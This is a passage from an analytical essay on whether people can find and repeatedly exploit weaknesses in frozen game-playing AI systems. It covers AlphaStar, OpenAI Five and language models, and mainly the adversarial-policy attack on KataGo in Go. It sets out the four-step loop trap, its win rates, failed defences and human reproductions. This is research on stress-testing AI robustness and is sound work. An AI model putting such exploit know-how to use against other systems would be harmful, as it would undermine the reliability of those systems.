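Some players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Korzekwa reports that they looked for an opponent who never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units. In recordings of the games they identified, AlphaStar sometimes blocked itself into its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to tactics that weren't working. Few of the players who saw these mistakes had a chance to test whether they could provoke them on demand.

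Bouchard reports a conjecture by some top players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept playing it and learned how to beat it. Grandmaster is the top league, with 200 places in each region. The number of games makes this doubtful. The two versions trained by self-play played 270 games in total, 90 of them by the final version. If every opponent had been one of the 200 European Grandmasters, each would have played AlphaStar 1.35 times on average, and not always the same agent. A few very active players may have played it more often, but most had little opportunity to study it.

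DeepMind also tried to prevent this. It stopped testing the intermediate version after players identified it, and it spread the final version's games over several accounts. The intermediate version's rating was still rising when the test stopped. If its opponents had already learned to beat it, its rating should have levelled off or fallen.

A player's win rate is expected to level off on a ladder, because the system matches the player with stronger opponents as their rating rises, until they win about half the time. DeepMind's formula calculates a player's chance of winning only from the gap between the two ratings. With a rating of 6,275, AlphaStar would beat a player rated 6,000 in about 69% of games and one rated 6,500 in about 35%. Its win rate would therefore fall as its opponents got stronger, even if none of them learned anything about it.

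Limits on AlphaStar's speed and view partly explain why its rating stopped where it did. In Korzekwa's analysis, the lowest peak AlphaStar needed to win a game against MaNa was just under 500 actions a minute, sustained for five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. In the ladder games he looked at, AlphaStar peaked at about 380, and not during combat. The ladder version also had to use a camera. In separate tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera and a substantially lower speed limit both reduced performance.

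These limits made the comparison with people fairer, and they could have lowered AlphaStar's rating even if no opponent had found a trick to beat it. More training might have raised the rating again. MaNa said after the ladder test that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. A player in a forum thread called *AlphaStar paper is out* predicted that AlphaStar's ratings would drop quickly once people knew they were playing it. That is plausible, but the ladder test was designed so that opponents would not know.

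### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI gave the public a better opportunity to look for weaknesses. Its system OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, with a restricted choice of characters. In April 2019, soon after it had beaten the reigning world champions, OpenAI opened it to all comers for a few days. About 3,200 teams played 7,257 games against it, and 29 of them won a total of 42. OpenAI Five therefore won 99.4% of its games. (Vinyals and colleagues describe this as defeating 99.4% of online players, but the figure is a share of games.)

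Each of the 29 teams must have won at least once, so the other 13 wins were repeat wins. A few teams therefore beat it more than once, but these totals don't show whether they had found an exploit or simply played very well.

The overall win rate can't settle that either, because a team that found a reliable trick and won ten games in a row would have lowered it by only 0.14 percentage points. But thousands of teams knew they were playing OpenAI Five and had every reason to look for a trick, and almost none won a game. If OpenAI Five had a serious weakness, an ordinary team couldn't find and use it within a few days. Not everyone adapts to a strong program as quickly as MaNa seems to have.

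### A best-of-five and a best-of-100

If neither player improves, a longer match favours the stronger one, because luck matters less as the number of games grows. If AlphaStar had a 60% chance of winning each game, for example, it would win a best-of-five about 68% of the time and most of the games in a 100-game match about 97% of the time. Bouchard's prediction therefore depends entirely on the person learning.

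The person would have plenty of time to learn, though. Suppose they start with a 40% chance of winning each of 100 games, then find a weakness that raises it to 70%. If this takes 20 games, they can expect to win 8 of those and 56 of the remaining 80, for a total of 64. Even if they needed 60 games to find the weakness, they could expect 52 wins.

The closest thing to a test of Bouchard's prediction took place at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, in November 2019. Spectators reported that AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1, though Serral had to play without his own equipment and settings. They also reported that another player won seven games out of ten and seemed to have figured out AlphaStar by the end. These results fit the prediction, but there were too few games to confirm it. If two players were equally good, a given player would win at least seven games out of ten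 17% of the time, and at least four out of five 19% of the time.

Bouchard is probably right about a long match against a single frozen version of AlphaStar. Professionals could see its flaws, it couldn't correct them, and 100 games would give a good player many chances to find one they could exploit repeatedly. The size of the human's advantage is guesswork. One fan in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* thought MaNa would win 100–0 after some practice, but AlphaStar played the rest of the game very well and would still take some games from someone who knew its weaknesses.

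Bouchard adds that AlphaStar could not keep up even if it continued learning during the match. But her ratio for how slowly it learns is for learning the whole game, and here it would only have to change its response to one tactic, such as the warp prism. That might take thousands of practice games, or very few. It could also play those games against itself overnight if it could reproduce the tactic.

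These matches show that people can adapt to an opponent within a few games and that these programs weren't built to adapt from one match to the next. They can't settle whether an AI system could learn from so few games, because none of the systems was learning while it played. A system that could learn between games might also fail to adapt, but that would need a separate test.

### Whether language models change their play after losing

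A language model with frozen weights can still change its play if its prompt includes a record of earlier games. If an opponent has played paper in 28 of the last 30 rounds, a model that uses the record well will start playing scissors. AlphaStar could not do this because it began each game without any information about previous ones. A language model can do it only if its harness keeps the record. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 showed that a harness that discards too much can make a capable model look much worse.

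*Learn2Play Bench* and *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* suggest that models adapt over repeated games, though less reliably than people. Neither study settles how a model would cope with an opponent who had found a winning trick and kept using it.

Changing after a loss isn't enough to stop such an opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. If the opponent has just played rock, the program will play paper, so the opponent should play scissors. The program will then play rock, and the opponent should play paper. The program changes its move every round but still loses every time because the rule behind its changes stays the same.

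A useful experiment would have people play many games against one model, some with the record of earlier games in its prompt and some without it. The players would know their opponent and earn money for each win, so they would have a reason to look for weaknesses. Researchers would count how many more times a winning trick worked after its first success. If the trick soon stopped working when the model had the record but kept working when the model didn't, the model would be learning from its losses without any change to its weights. The players should be free to switch tricks, because a model that had learned to block one attack might still lose to another.

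## The attack on superhuman Go programs

The best-documented case of a person repeatedly beating a much stronger program comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. A strong amateur then learned the winning method from the attacking program's games.

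### The rules needed to follow the attack

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points is alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both points, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two such points nor connect to a living group is usually dead, meaning the opponent can capture it at any time. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

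### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through likely continuations, and a setting limits how many positions it may visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any person when it is allowed more than 128 visits per move.

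The attacking program began as a small network with random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to that network's weights.

The researchers first trained the attacking program against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a beginner would lose every game to the latest one. They moved to a later version each time the program won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

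The first attack they found was little more than a loophole that tricked KataGo into passing too early, while stray enemy stones still prevented it from scoring most of its territory. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but it stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers also blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass. They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious flaw.

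These are the second attack's results against the ordinary, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacking program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, taken from the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move every time.

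Training this attack took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use a higher estimate of KataGo's total, which lowers the share to 10%. The attacking program trained on about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

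### How the trap works

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacking program places a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The attacking program slowly encircles the loop from outside, which takes away its liberties. KataGo is far ahead by now and often plays elsewhere.
4. When the loop can no longer escape, the attacking program fills its last liberties and captures all of it. This usually decides the game.

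KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the loop in time. That group has few liberties and cannot be defended.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. Before the tenth move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, reasonably, since its opponent had played badly. The attacking program began building the small group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

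KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, when it has long been too late to save the loop.

### What is known about the cause

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network counts some liberties more than once. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points in each layer, so information from distant stones arrives over several layers. In a loop of stones, that information can travel back to where it started. If the network doesn't separate repeated information from new information, a loop with five liberties might look as safe as a group with ten.

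Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the loop itself matters. They took positions with a loop and changed one or two stones to break it, choosing changes that had almost no effect on the real state of the game. Many versions of KataGo still judged the two positions very differently. The clearest differences inside the network were in a few parts of its 26th layer. Later training on loops changed the same parts, which links them to the mistake but doesn't prove that it starts there.

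To test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. This program had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, which may never produce a serious attack on a loop, but they haven't ruled out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

### Other programs and ordinary players

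Without further training, the attacking program also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. It did so even though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

The attacking program is weak against people. Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The researchers also let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice.

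KataGo beats professionals but loses to the attacking program, which itself loses to novices. The attacking program exploits one kind of mistake that KataGo makes and isn't better at Go in general. It might have done slightly better against people if it had predicted their moves with a model of human play, but the researchers doubt that this would have made much difference.

### The human games

Kellin Pelrine, another of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, studied records of the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project and the strongest program on KGS at the time.

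He also won games in which the program started with 3, 5 and 9 extra stones. A human professional with 9 extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent. In other games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

The human player had no computer help during the 15 games, according to both the paper and Engadget's article, though the article's title, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, could suggest otherwise. The bot had helped earlier by discovering the attack.

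The attacking program learned this trick slowly. It trained on a million games, which would take a person about 280 years at ten games a day. Human players hadn't found the trick, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a training partner and analysis tool since 2019. Most were probably trying to learn from KataGo rather than make it fail. Still, their failure to find the trick counts against the idea that good players will soon find any serious flaw in a frozen program.

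People learned the attack much faster once they had examples of it. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Sources disagree about how much skill the attack takes. Vice's *a human amateur beat a top go playing ai using a simple trick* says even intermediate players could exploit the flaw. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, says its readers probably couldn't do it themselves, and compares Pelrine's strength to that of an international master in chess. The post is more persuasive. Recognising that a loop is in danger is much easier than creating the danger, because the attacker has to complete the encirclement against a very strong opponent and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

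### Attempts to fix the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on the attack. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions where the trap was already under way, and he spent hours adding similar positions with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The researchers then trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different version of the trap, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

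Wu kept adding positions, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions and tried two defences of their own.

One defence was an arms race with nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest attack, playing 18% of its games against the attacking program and the rest against itself. The attacking program then trained against the new version of KataGo. The other defence was the vision transformer, which reached the level of top human players when it searched heavily.

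| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a loop | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loops | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
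| After nine rounds | Final attack of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attack trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of the gift attack and the new loop attack to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen to 0% and 3% under the conditions in the table. The attack with larger loops then beat that version.

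The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But the defender was weaker at ordinary Go, and lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo its training had started from. The attack on the transformer is also less impressive than it looks, because the transformer had much less training than KataGo and the attacking program used over four times as much computing in total.

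Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert also reproduced two of the new attacks, the larger-loop one and the one on the transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo playing without search.

Another group combined a convolutional network with a transformer in 2024. Tseng and colleagues report that the combined network handled a set of loop positions better but was still vulnerable.

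### A missing concept or a rare blind spot

These results may mean that KataGo never learned a general idea of when a group is alive. A person who understands liberties can apply the idea to a loop without having seen one before, because the rule for capture is the same for every shape. KataGo's skill seems to depend on the shapes that come up in its own games, where loops are very rare.

The failed defences are stronger evidence for this than the original attack. Judging by its published totals, KataGo played roughly 25 million games between December 2022 and May 2024. Even if only 0.08% of them started from the special positions, that is about 20,000 games, and the true number is probably several times higher. KataGo still lost to larger loops after this training.

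In the arms race, many of the new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the loop or the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences seem subtle to people and barely affect how hard the trap is to avoid. They conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

KataGo's earlier history supports the same conclusion. Go programs have long struggled with ladders, which are chains of forced moves across the board and often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo's developers solved this by adding a hand-written routine that detects ladders and passes the result to the network. They used another routine to supply liberty counts.

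The other reading is that any fixed player has rare blind spots, and that a determined search will find some of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) takes this view, comparing the Go result to images altered to make classifiers fail. On this view, the attack measures how robust KataGo is to an opponent trained to beat it, but gives little evidence of how fast KataGo learns, because KataGo, like AlphaStar, was not updated while it played.

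People may have similar blind spots. Nobody can play a million games against a Go professional who doesn't learn from them, so we don't know what such a search would find. Tseng and colleagues cite 2023 research suggesting that subtle changes to images, designed to fool image classifiers, also influence human perception.

This second reading explains why KataGo has a flaw, but not why people can see the flaw so easily. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that addresses this. They call a system human-robust if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would almost always avoid the trap.

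Novices beat the attacking program, but this is weaker evidence that they understand loops. An early and much weaker version of KataGo also resisted one of the attacks that appeared during training. Wang and colleagues think it did so because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones, and they point out that human beginners do the same.

Comparing Pelrine's study of some game records directly with KataGo's 20,000 or more practice games would also be unfair, because he had to learn one way of carrying out the attack, while KataGo had to learn to resist every version of it. People can explain the danger to each other in a sentence, but KataGo learns only from positions and results. A fairer test would show novices and a network the same few loop positions, without explanation, and then measure how well each handles loops of other shapes.

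The original attack is therefore mainly evidence about robustness and about how poorly KataGo's knowledge extends to unusual shapes. The defences are more informative about learning, because they suggest that this kind of network needs a great many examples to learn a general idea that people pick up easily, if it learns the idea at all. They don't show that other kinds of AI system have this limitation.

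KataGo's training was much better at blocking a particular attack. Each new defender in the arms race, searching 256 positions per move, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attack. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could be updated while its opponent is still looking for a weakness. This would test how fast the program learns much more directly than a match against a frozen copy would.
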